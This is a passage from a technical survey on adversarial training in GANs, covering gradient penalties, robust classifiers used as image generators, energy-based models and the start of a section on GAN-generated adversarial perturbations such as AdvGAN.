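$$-\log D(x+\delta) \approx -\log D(x) + \epsilon\,(1 - D(x))\,\lVert g \rVert_2 .$$

Training lowers the whole right-hand side, whose second term is a gradient penalty, so adversarial training of a discriminator is close to ordinary GAN training with a gradient penalty. In their Rob-GAN paper, Liu and Hsieh call the penalised loss the "linear expansion" of adversarial training. They write the penalty with the Euclidean norm, but their attacks limit the change to each pixel, which would correspond to a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

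The approximation can fail badly where the discriminator is confident but its score is steep. Suppose $D(x) = 0.99$ for a real image and the score, which is the logit of $D(x)$, has a slope of 100. A change of length 0.1 can lower the score from 4.6 to $-5.4$, which raises the loss from 0.01 to 5.4. The formula predicts a loss of only 0.11, because the loss barely changes with the score at the starting point. Penalising the gradient of the score instead of the loss avoids this problem. But any gradient penalty at a single point can miss a score that is flat there and drops sharply nearby. An attack with several steps might find that drop.

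Random noise can also approximate a gradient penalty. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel changes a linear score by an amount whose mean square is $\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert_2^2$, so the penalty can be estimated by comparing an image's scores with and without a little noise, which avoids computing the derivative of a derivative. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attack of the same Euclidean length as the noise would make the squared change in score about 3,072 times as large. Noise, penalties and attacks all mainly discourage steep slopes while the score stays nearly linear, though with different strengths, and attacks have a distinct effect only where the score curves.

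### Margins, spectral normalisation and label smoothing

Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective*, arrive at gradient penalties from another direction. The margin of an image is its distance from the decision boundary, which is also the size of the smallest change that flips the discriminator's answer. For a nearly linear score it is about

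$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert g \rVert} ,$$

with the Euclidean norm of $g$ for Euclidean distances and the sum of absolute entries for per-pixel ones. With a score of 5 and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, the two margins are 1 and 0.71.

Training can't maximise this ratio directly, because multiplying the score by ten also multiplies its gradient by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged. A gradient penalty limits the gradient while the classification loss pushes the scores of the two classes apart. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas tested this on two spirals of different sizes. The average margin was about 0.25 without a penalty and between 0.31 and 0.85 with one, depending on the penalty and the norm.

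They also argue that a large margin gives the generator a better gradient. In their example, the real data are at 1, the fakes are at $-1$, and $D$ is an S-shaped curve between them. If the slope of $D$ can't exceed 1, its slope at the fakes is 0.07. Raising the limit to 2 reduces that to about 0.003, because the steeper curve is almost flat by the time it reaches the fakes.

This argument depends on the generator's loss. The usual loss follows the slope of $\log D$, which in the same example is about 3.9 with the first discriminator and 8 with the second, so the steeper discriminator gives the larger gradient. For most GANs, the benefit of a large margin must therefore come from something else, such as a more reliable gradient direction.

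Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the discriminator's slope everywhere instead of only at sampled images. It estimates the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch an input, then divides the matrix by that factor. If a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, the normalised matrix stretches them by 1 and 0.25. Common activation functions never stretch their input, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, compared with a bound of about 800,000 for AlexNet.

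*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) reports that spectral normalisation takes much less computation than penalties, which have a softer effect. However, spectral normalisation doesn't rule out adversarial examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The score of a discriminator with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could therefore change by up to 1.74. The hinge loss, which is often used with spectral normalisation, stops training the discriminator to separate real images from fakes once the real ones score above 1 and the fakes below $-1$, so a change of 1.74 could cover most of that gap of 2.

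Label smoothing, which Goodfellow recommended partly as a protection against attacks, changes the discriminator's targets instead of its slope. With his target of 0.9, the logit for an obviously real image settles near $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, whereas with a target of 1 it can keep growing. Smoothing limits the scale of the score, but the margin doesn't depend on that scale, so a smoothed discriminator could be less confident and still have its boundary just as close to the images.

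### Penalising what an attack can change

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, prove that a robust discriminator gives the generator a smoother objective. Let $\ell(G)$ be the value of the GAN objective when the discriminator responds as well as it can to $G$. Let $G + u$ be a second generator whose images each differ from those of $G$ by a small change $u$. The best discriminator for the first generator, $D_G$, may not be the best for the second, so $\ell(G+u) \ge V(D_G, G+u)$. This gives

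$$\ell(G) - \ell(G+u) \;\le\; V(D_G, G) - V(D_G, G+u) .$$

The terms for real images cancel on the right, leaving the average change in the discriminator's loss when generated images move by $u$. This change is small if $D_G$ is robust. Exchanging the two generators bounds the difference in the other direction, so a slight change to the generated images can't cause a jump in the objective, even after the discriminator has adapted. This avoids the plateau in the Jensen–Shannon divergence for distributions that don't overlap. But this argument doesn't show that the smoother objective leads to better images.

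To obtain such a discriminator, Zhou and Krähenbühl add a penalty at each generated image,

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_z \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \delta} \big(s(G(z)) - s(G(z)+v)\big)^2 ,$$

and use one normalised gradient step to approximate the maximum. They call this adversarial regularisation. A stronger version, robust feature matching, compares the activations in the discriminator's last hidden layer instead of its final scores. They tested both with three GAN losses, tuning the settings for each combination. The table gives the FID scores.

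| Dataset and loss | None | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularisation | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| CIFAR-10, least squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| CelebA, original | 34.63 | 14.23 | 19.61 | 12.04 | 12.15 |
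| CelebA, least squares | 36.27 | 14.06 | 21.56 | 15.60 | 11.45 |
| CelebA, Wasserstein | 53.50 | 19.41 | 16.12 | 14.16 | 13.40 |

Robust feature matching beat the gradient penalty in every row. Zhou and Krähenbühl also drew 55 random combinations of loss, architecture, batch size and learning rate, and trained four versions of each on CIFAR-10. Robust feature matching gave the best FID for 37 combinations and the worst for 3, while training without regularisation gave the best for 1 and the worst for 39. So the advantage doesn't seem to depend on one favourable set-up.

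### Training on attacked images

Li and colleagues, who counted near-duplicates among generated images, tried a more direct method called Direct Adversarial Training. Before each discriminator update, they alter every real and generated image with one plain gradient step, which moves the image's score towards the average score of the other group. The discriminator then trains on the altered images with their original labels, while the generator's update uses unaltered images.

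The squared-norm term from the table of attacks appears here as a penalty, but it can change sign. If the discriminator scores a real image below the average fake, the step raises the score instead of lowering it, and the term rewards a steep slope. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps the discriminator escape errors.

On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the FID of SNGAN, a GAN with spectral normalisation, from 19.75 to 17.93. Across three GANs and five datasets, it improved FID measured against the training images in all 15 cases, although one model's FID on CIFAR-10 fell only from 17.71 to 17.69. It also allowed a small DCGAN to train at learning rates that otherwise made training fail.

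Li and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using Zhou and Krähenbühl's published code as a base:

| Loss | None | Gradient penalty, target 1 | Gradient penalty, target 0 | Adversarial regularisation | Direct Adversarial Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.20 | 27.80 | 29.76 | 29.37 | 26.98 |
| Least squares | 25.20 | 24.40 | 28.67 | 26.49 | 24.38 |
| Wasserstein | 29.43 | 26.03 | 43.06 | 27.26 | 25.67 |

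Direct Adversarial Training had the lowest FID in each row, but its lead over the usual gradient penalty was only 0.82, 0.02 and 0.36. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The rerun also weakens the earlier result, in which adversarial regularisation lowered FID by about 10 with the original loss. In the rerun, it lowered FID by less than 1 with that loss and raised it with the least-squares loss. Either its benefit depends heavily on the training settings, or the two groups tuned it differently.

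Apart from the change of sign, the penalty with target 0 is the same as the one Li and colleagues derive from their own method, yet it did much worse than that method. They attribute the difference to their method's ability to relax the penalty when the discriminator is wrong. They don't report the penalty strength they used, and a poor choice could also explain some of the gap.

The effect depends heavily on where the attack enters training. When Li and colleagues attacked only real images, SNGAN's FID was 19.48, and when they attacked only fakes, it was 19.64, both slightly better than the baseline of 19.75. Most of the benefit appeared only when they attacked both kinds of image. When they instead altered images only during the generator's update, the FID rose to 309 and training collapsed. They say that this breaks the generator's gradient. One possible reason is that the attack makes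 each fake look more real to the discriminator before the generator's loss is computed, so the loss is based on images that the generator didn't produce.

Perturbing the generator's input is safer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Network*, look for small changes to the noise vector that make the resulting image less convincing, and train the generator to do better on those inputs as well. Every image in this update really comes from the generator. They also attack the discriminator's real and generated images, and report improvements over five GANs. (Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018), in *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*, use "robust" differently, for GANs that can learn even when an adversary corrupts some of the discriminator's feedback.)

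### Does a steep discriminator slow training down?

Rob-GAN trains its discriminator on real images altered by a PGD attack and on unaltered generated images. The discriminator also learns to predict each image's class, so it can later serve as a robust classifier.

Liu and Hsieh argue that a steep discriminator slows GAN training. Suppose the discriminator rejects the current images with scores near 0, and one update of the generator's weights from $w$ to $w'$ raises the scores to nearly 1. If the discriminator and generator have Lipschitz constants $L_D$ and $L_G$, then

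$$1 \lesssim L_D L_G \lVert w' - w \rVert, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert w' - w \rVert \gtrsim \frac{1}{L_D L_G} .$$

With $L_G = 10$, the weights must move by at least 0.1 if $L_D = 1$, but may move by as little as 0.01 if $L_D = 10$. Liu and Hsieh conclude that a generator trained against a steep discriminator makes only small movements and therefore converges slowly.

The bound gives the smallest change to the generator's weights that could fool the discriminator. It doesn't prove that steepness wastes training time, because the change that training makes depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. The bound also doesn't show whether a small change is useless. Near the end of successful training, the generator may need only small corrections. Steepness wastes time only if the discriminator keeps developing new blind spots, and the bound doesn't show that it does.

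Liu and Hsieh's experiments are better evidence. On two versions of a 143-class subset of ImageNet, adding the attack made GAN training converge three to seven times faster. With a modified classification loss, Rob-GAN passed the Inception Score of a strong spectral-normalisation GAN within 25 epochs at 64 by 64 pixels, and within 50 at 128 by 128. Liu and Hsieh ran both losses with and without the attack, so the new loss alone doesn't explain the speed-up.

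The saving in computation is probably smaller, because every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the discriminator. Rob-GAN trains its generator to make images that the discriminator assigns confidently to the right class, and the Inception Score also rewards confident classification. So a faster rise in that score may partly reflect more recognisable classes rather than more realistic images.

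The generator also helped the classifier. Liu and Hsieh found that during ordinary adversarial training, the loss became fairly flat around training images but kept getting steeper around test images. They added generated images to the training data and attacked both real and generated images during a final round of fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. On the ImageNet subset at 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy without an attack rose from 20.05% to 32.4%.

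### Is it resistance or smoothness that helps?

Zhou and Krähenbühl's results suggest that stronger attacks during training don't help more, though they should if resistance to attacks were what mattered. They repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with FGSM and PGD for both of their methods and all three losses, and PGD, the stronger attack, gave a worse FID in all six comparisons. Li and colleagues found that two steps worked best with a step size of 0.6, but with a step size of 1, extra steps made the images worse. Taking more steps of the same size also makes the change larger, so their result may reflect the size of the attack more than its quality.

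Training on random noise is another useful comparison because it does little to protect classifiers from attacks. On CelebA with the least-squares loss, Zhou and Krähenbühl found that noise lowered FID from 36.27 to 14.06, a better score than with adversarial regularisation. Smoothing seems to account for much of the improvement there. On CIFAR-10, adversarial regularisation helped with all three losses, but noise helped only slightly with the original loss and hurt with the other two.

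Terjék provides the best evidence that attacks can add something. A Wasserstein GAN needs a discriminator with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One could enforce this directly by picking two images and penalising the discriminator if their scores differ by more than the distance between them. Earlier attempts with random pairs had worked poorly on CIFAR-10, probably because random pairs rarely reveal the steepest direction. Terjék instead uses an attack to find the second image, with the penalty

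$$\lambda\,\Big(\frac{|s(x) - s(x+r)|}{\lVert r \rVert_2} - 1\Big)_+^2 .$$

The subscript $+$ means that slopes below 1 incur no penalty. The attack chooses the direction of $r$ with one gradient-based step and draws the length of $r$ at random between 0.1 and 10.

"Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization" (Terjék, 2020) uses an attack to find small input changes that shift the discriminator's output by more than a set limit, and penalizes those violations. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, this penalty gave an average FID of 12.96 (lower is better), compared with 15.42 in Terjék's own run with a penalty on gradients above 1. Gradient norms at the training points settled near 5 with both penalties, so neither enforced the intended limit of 1, but the attack found far more violations in the discriminator trained with the gradient penalty. Two discriminators with similar average gradient norms can therefore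 differ in how well they resist attacks, and here the more resistant one gave better images.

But the adversarial penalty did worse than the gradient penalty on CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its best FID was 14.65, compared with 8.69 for the gradient penalty. Terjék notes that the existing code may have been tuned for the gradient penalty.

Too much resistance could also harm training. If every generated image lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a real one, a discriminator whose answer stays the same under all changes of size up to $\epsilon$ can't tell them apart. The generator then can't learn from it to remove the remaining differences, even if people can see them. The size of the changes the discriminator resists should therefore shrink as the images improve. To separate the effect of resistance from that of smoothness, one could train discriminators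 against attacks of different strengths while keeping their average slopes equal, then compare their resistance and the resulting images.

### R1 and R2 in current GANs

Recent GANs have mostly kept the gradient penalty and left out the attack. The usual form penalises the squared slope of the score:

$$R_1 = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\lVert \nabla_x s(x) \rVert_2^2, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\lVert \nabla_x s(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

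$R_1$ penalizes the discriminator's slope on real images, and $R_2$ penalizes it on generated ones. Both push the slope toward zero, whereas the original penalty for Wasserstein GANs pushes it toward 1. The target of zero is meant to help training converge. As in the Dirac-GAN, any slope that remains once the generator matches the data pushes the generator away again. This justification doesn't involve adversarial examples.

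Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, use both penalties in a GAN they call R3GAN. Its loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, which is meant to prevent the generator from ignoring parts of the data. They compared penalties on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged with both this loss and the original GAN loss, and varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 kinds of image with the original loss and all 1,000 with the new one.

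Whenever training diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, so flattening the discriminator's score around real images does little to control it around generated ones. Li and colleagues' results with attacks on only one kind of image are consistent with this, although their GAN improved little rather than diverging.

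Image quality improved mainly because of other changes. On 256 by 256 pixel faces from the FFHQ dataset, Huang and colleagues first stripped StyleGAN2 down to a simple network, which already used $R_1$ and had an FID of 12.46. Their new loss and $R_2$ lowered the FID only to 11.65. A more modern architecture lowered it to 7.05, and the final, fully trained model reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. They argue that the stable loss made the simpler and more modern design possible, so it may have contributed more than the direct drop in FID suggests.

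In BigGAN, the $R_1$ penalty stabilised training but substantially lowered the Inception Score. Reducing the penalty over time is one possible compromise. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), which includes a GAN for predicting future states in reinforcement learning, follows the R3GAN recipe with both penalties. After trying several schedules, it settled on a penalty strength that falls steadily from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.005 at the end.

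## Can a classifier trained against attacks generate images without a generator?

Adversarial training aims only to make a classifier resist attacks, but it also changes the images that attacks produce. Suppose an attack pushes a photograph of a dog towards "bird", with a budget many times larger than the one used in training. A robust classifier's gradient then adds recognisable parts of a bird. With an ordinary classifier, the same process makes imperceptible and meaningless changes, as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* notes. Researchers call the robust classifier's gradients perceptually aligned. (They also change what people see, as Gaziv and colleagues found.)

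### Images from one robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used these gradients to generate images. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with a Euclidean budget of 3. They then generated each image in three steps:

1. Choose a class and fit a Gaussian to its training images, which captures their average and how their pixels vary together.
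2. Draw a random image from the Gaussian. It has plausible colours but no clear object.
3. Take 60 steps of PGD to lower the loss for the chosen class, while keeping the image within a Euclidean distance of 40 from the draw.

That distance is 13 times the training budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows the values in the image to change by about 26 levels out of 255 on average. PGD is deterministic here, so all the variety within a class comes from the random starting images.

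The table gives the Inception Scores. WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

| Dataset | Real training images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but had a much worse FID, 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which are likely to transfer to the Inception classifier. The Inception Score is therefore weak evidence of quality, especially since Barratt and Sharma got a score of 986 with noise. The randomly selected samples in the paper are better evidence, because they show recognisable objects from many classes, even though the classifier that produced them labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly.

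The same gradients could fill in missing parts of photographs, turn sketches into pictures and change horses into zebras. However, they add whatever the classifier has learned to associate with a class. One classifier, adversarially trained with a max-norm budget to separate horses from zebras, seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and its gradients did not turn zebras into plausible horses.

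### Why the gradient follows the data

The earlier example of data on a line in a plane shows how adversarial training can have this effect. The positives are at $(1, 0)$, the negatives are at $(-1, 0)$, and the score is $x_1 + 10x_2$. Moving a distance of 2 along the gradient from a negative point takes us to about $(-0.8, 2)$, where the score is about 19. This is far above the positives' score of 1, but the point has hardly moved towards them.

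Suppose we now train the classifier against attacks that can move a point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. At first, an attack can lower the score of a positive point by about 5, which is enough to flip its classification. The weight on $x_2$ makes the attack stronger and doesn't help to separate the classes, so training removes it. The gradient becomes $(1, 0)$, and moving a negative point a distance of 2 along it takes the point exactly to the positives.

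Srinivas, Bordt and colleagues generalize this explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They prove that if a model is more robust off the data manifold than on it, its input gradients lie approximately on the manifold. A classifier that gives the true class probabilities has this off-manifold robustness. They also found it in networks trained with PGD, gradient penalties or random noise, and it correlated well with how closely the gradients resembled those of generative models.

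They distinguish weak and excessive robustness from an intermediate level that matches the ideal classifier, so more robustness doesn't always help. In the line example, an attack with a budget of 1 can already make the two classes coincide.

This account explains which way the gradient points but not where the sampler should stop. If the sampler reaches the positives at $(1, 0)$ and takes another step of length 2, it lands at $(3, 0)$, where the score is even higher but there are no data. To avoid this, it needs a limit on distance or a score that stops rising once the sampler reaches real images.

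### A classifier's outputs as a density

An energy-based model has such a score. It assigns every image a number called the energy, which is low for probable images, and its density is proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that any ordinary classifier can be read this way. If $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's logit for class $y$, then

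$$p(x, y) \propto e^{f_y(x)}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}, \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)} .$$

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the usual class probabilities. The densities are unnormalised because nobody can compute the total over all possible images.

Ordinary training doesn't make $p(x)$ meaningful, however. A two-class classifier might give one image logits of 2 and 0, and another image of the same class logits of 12 and 10. Both images get a probability of 0.88 for the first class, so their classification loss is the same, but the second has a density about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as high.

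Grathwohl and colleagues therefore added a second, contrastive training goal, which lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. They drew these images with Langevin sampling, a series of gradient steps with added noise, much as Che and colleagues did with latent vectors. The method takes about 20 sampling steps per update, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026). On CIFAR-10, their joint energy-based model, JEM, reached 92.9% accuracy and an FID of 38.4, but training was unstable.

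Adversarial training has a similar loop. In terms of energy, its loss on an attacked image is

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta) = E(x+\delta,\, y) - E(x+\delta), \qquad E(x, y) = -f_y(x) .$$

Suppose an attack alters an image of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog. Training on the altered image raises its "cat" logit and lowers its "dog" logit. The attack has in effect found an image that the model wrongly treats as a probable dog, and training makes it less probable. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) interprets adversarial examples this way, as the negative samples of contrastive training. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) argues that adversarial training also flattens the energy around real images.

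The resemblance is limited because adding the same amount to every logit at an image changes its density $p(x)$ but not the class probabilities, the loss or the attack. The adversarial loss therefore compares classes at each image and can affect $p(x)$ only indirectly, through the way the network computes its logits. This may be one reason why robust classifiers give good directions for changing an image but poor stopping points.

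There is also some evidence that generative training can make a classifier robust. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, trained an energy-based model on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The model classified only 49.6% of unaltered images correctly, but for max-norm budgets above 13 levels it was more accurate under attack than the robust network of Mądry and colleagues.

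### An attack in place of the generator

Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, replaced the generator of a GAN with PGD. Their only network is a discriminator $D$, which they train as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real images, such as faces, and a batch of unrelated pictures. For faces, the unrelated pictures came from ImageNet.
2. Run PGD on the unrelated pictures to raise the discriminator's score, with a fixed number of steps but no budget.
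3. Update the discriminator to give the real images high scores and the altered pictures low ones.
4. Discard the altered pictures and start again with new ones. As training proceeds, increase the number of PGD steps, on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 25.

The PGD attack produces the fake images used in training. After training, the same attack generates images from new, unrelated pictures.

The objective is the same as in a GAN, but the discriminator moves first and the attack responds, as in adversarial training. Yin, Li and Rohde find the ideal solution with a short argument. Let $\alpha$ be the discriminator's highest output anywhere. An unlimited attack moves every picture to a point with that output, so the discriminator's objective is at most

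$$\log\alpha + \log(1-\alpha) \le -\log 4,$$

with equality only at $\alpha = 1/2$. The best discriminator therefore outputs 1/2 wherever real images can occur and at most 1/2 everywhere else.

GAN theory does not specify how the discriminator should score images away from the data. Here the attack can reach every point, so no meaningless image may score above the real ones. The drawback is that the discriminator learns only which images are possible, not how common they are. If 90% of the training images showed cats and 10% dogs, an ideal discriminator would score both at 1/2.

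The argument assumes that the attack always finds the highest score. In a two-dimensional test, Yin, Li and Rohde started all the attacks from one corner, and false peaks remained in places the attacks never reached. On CIFAR-10, the FID was best when the starting pictures were most varied. Langevin sampling uses noise to help it escape false peaks, and varied starting pictures make up for the lack of noise in PGD.

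The first attempt on faces failed in a way that resembles the 2014 worry about GANs. Within a few hundred updates, the discriminator separated faces from altered pictures perfectly, while the altered pictures showed no facial features. Yin, Li and Rohde think the discriminator had learned only a few low-level features, which gave the attack no useful direction. Adding the $R_1$ gradient penalty solved the problem.

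The finished discriminator for faces resisted small attacks but not large ones. When the attack could move an ImageNet photograph a Euclidean distance of up to 7, a real face outscored the attacked photograph in 99.9% of pairs. When the limit was 100, it did so in only 4%. The sampler can make changes of comparable size, since it takes 20 steps of length 8 and so can move a picture by up to 160. An ideal discriminator would never score an altered picture above a real face, so this one is far from ideal. The sampler has to stop after a chosen number of steps because longer runs give oversaturated images.

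On CIFAR-10, the method reached an FID of 13.21, slightly better than BigGAN's 14.73 but worse than StyleGAN2's 9.9 and an early diffusion model's 3.17. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, it reached 17.31, compared with 8.03 for a GAN from 2017.

### One network that classifies and generates

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, combined this discriminator with a robust classifier. One network does both jobs, with the loss

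$$-\log p(y \mid x_{\text{adv}}) \;-\; \log \sigma(-E(x)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - \sigma(-E(x'))\big) .$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The other two train the network as a discriminator with logit $-E(x)$. Here $x$ is a real image, $x'$ is an unrelated image after $T$ steps of PGD, and $\sigma$ converts the logit into a probability. Since $E(x)$ depends on the overall level of the logits, these two terms determine that level, which the classification loss leaves free.

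Training starts from an existing robust classifier and adds the discriminator terms. The network no longer needs the $R_1$ penalty, because adversarial training of the classifier already keeps the slope on real images small. The published version of the paper, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), gives the following results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 3 as the attack. DAT stands for Dual Adversarial Training.

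| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID | Sampling steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 | 13 |
| ResNet-50, DAT, $T = 15$ | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 | 14 |
| ResNet-50, DAT, $T = 30$ | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 | 14 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training only | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, DAT, $T = 110$ | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 | 36 |
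| EGC, a diffusion-based classifier | 78.90% | 13.56% | 6.05 | 1,000 |
| BigGAN-deep | – | – | 6.95 | 1 |
| VAR-d30, an autoregressive generator | – | – | 1.73 | 10 |

The discriminator terms improved FID substantially for both networks, as expected if adversarial training alone leaves the density largely undetermined. Images improved but accuracy fell, and more PGD steps during training increased both effects. ConvNeXt-L's apparent gain in accuracy under attack is misleading because the original classifier was trained against max-norm attacks, while the test used Euclidean ones.

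Accuracy fell less on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, with 40 PGD steps, FID fell from 28.41 to 9.12, accuracy fell from 92.43% to 91.92%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 75.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by more than six points.

Related methods choose the negative samples differently. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) starts from real training examples of one class and changes them towards another. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aligns the energies of clean, attacked and generated images. An online summary of the paper reports 90.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 68.76% under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42, which is much worse than the FID of Dual Adversarial Training.

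### Is robustness necessary?

Santurkar and colleagues describe robustness as the key ingredient of their method. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, challenge this by obtaining images from models that nobody had adversarially trained. They keep the model as it is and change the search, optimising the image at many resolutions at once. In a scheme of this kind, the image is a sum

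$$x = \sum_r U_r(p_r),$$

where $p_r$ is a small picture at resolution $r$ and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size.

One value in a coarse picture controls a whole block of pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. In a block of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a gradient of size $g$, the 1,024 gradients add up to $1{,}024g$ if their signs agree but only about $32g$ if their signs are random. The coarse pictures therefore respond much more strongly to the part of the gradient that is consistent across an area than to the noise-like part, though the finest picture can still contain noise.

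This is consistent with the observation that free pixel changes on an ordinary classifier produce noise. It suggests that an ordinary model's gradient also contains information about visible structure, mixed with much else. Adversarial training removes much of the unwanted part, while Fort and Whitaker's search filters it out afterwards. When people use a GAN's discriminator to refine the generator's images, the generator acts as a similar filter. Earlier experimenters also used CLIP to steer the latent vectors of GANs, but there the GAN supplied the knowledge of what images look like.

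The joint models give further evidence that accuracy under attack doesn't determine image quality. SADA-JEM, an improved version of JEM, has an FID of 9.41 on CIFAR-10 with only 31.93% accuracy under attack, while a classifier with adversarial training alone has 75.73% accuracy under attack but an FID of 28.41. The ConvNeXt-L classifier was also robust, but the table lists zero sampling steps for it, so its FID of 44.46 seems to be that of the unaltered starting photographs. That would mean PGD could not improve on them.

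The usual kind of robustness is therefore not sufficient, and it is probably not necessary if something else restricts the search or trains the density. But SADA-JEM resists attacks to some extent without being trained to, so good generative gradients and some robustness may tend to develop together.

### Cost, variety and the gap to other generators

Dual Adversarial Training takes 1.05 to 1.56 times as much computation as adversarial training alone, which already takes a lot. Generating an image with ConvNeXt-L takes 36 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. This is about 5 times as fast as LDM-4-G, a diffusion model from 2022 with an FID of 3.60, but a GAN takes only one forward pass.

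The sampler also needs starting pictures. For ImageNet, Yin, Zhang and colleagues took 350,000 photographs from another collection, excluding those whose labels overlapped with ImageNet's classes, and reserved 50,000 of them for measuring FID. Each generated image is an altered photograph and may keep the original's background and layout, which probably helps with variety and realism. A plain robust ResNet-50 had an FID of 15.12 starting from such photographs, compared with the 36.0 that Santurkar and colleagues obtained starting from Gaussian draws, although other settings also differed. Training can start from random noise instead, and Yin, Zhang and colleagues call the resulting image quality reasonable.

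Their best FID matches that of VAR-d16, a smaller version of the autoregressive generator in the table. The largest version reaches an FID of 1.73, but it has about ten times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-L. The FID gap may understate the difference in quality, because PGD follows a classifier's gradient and FID uses a classifier's features. Yin, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their high Inception Scores probably come from optimising classifier confidence.

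*AdvFD* (2026) fine-tunes ImageNet generators, including some one-step generators, to lower Fréchet distances directly. Because a lower distance may then not mean better images, it also measures the distance in the features of three networks that it didn't use for training. The same check on images from Dual Adversarial Training, or a comparison by human judges, would show how much of that method's low FID reflects better images.

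## How have GANs been used to attack and defend classifiers?

Researchers can use a robust classifier to generate images, and they can also use a generator to attack a classifier. Most GAN-based attacks involve three networks: a generator, its discriminator, and a separate classifier that the attacker wants to fool. The discriminator serves only to make the generator's images realistic, so these attacks test whether the generator can fool the separate classifier, not whether it fools its own discriminator.

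### A generator that outputs perturbations

PGD computes each perturbation separately, by repeated gradient steps. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, instead trained a generator to produce perturbations in a single pass. Their system, AdvGAN, takes a real image $x$ and adds the generator's output $G(x)$ to it. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c\big).$$

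The first term is the target classifier's loss for the wrong class the attacker wants. The second is the usual GAN term, with a discriminator that learns to distinguish $x + G(x)$ from real images. The third is zero unless the perturbation is longer than $c$.

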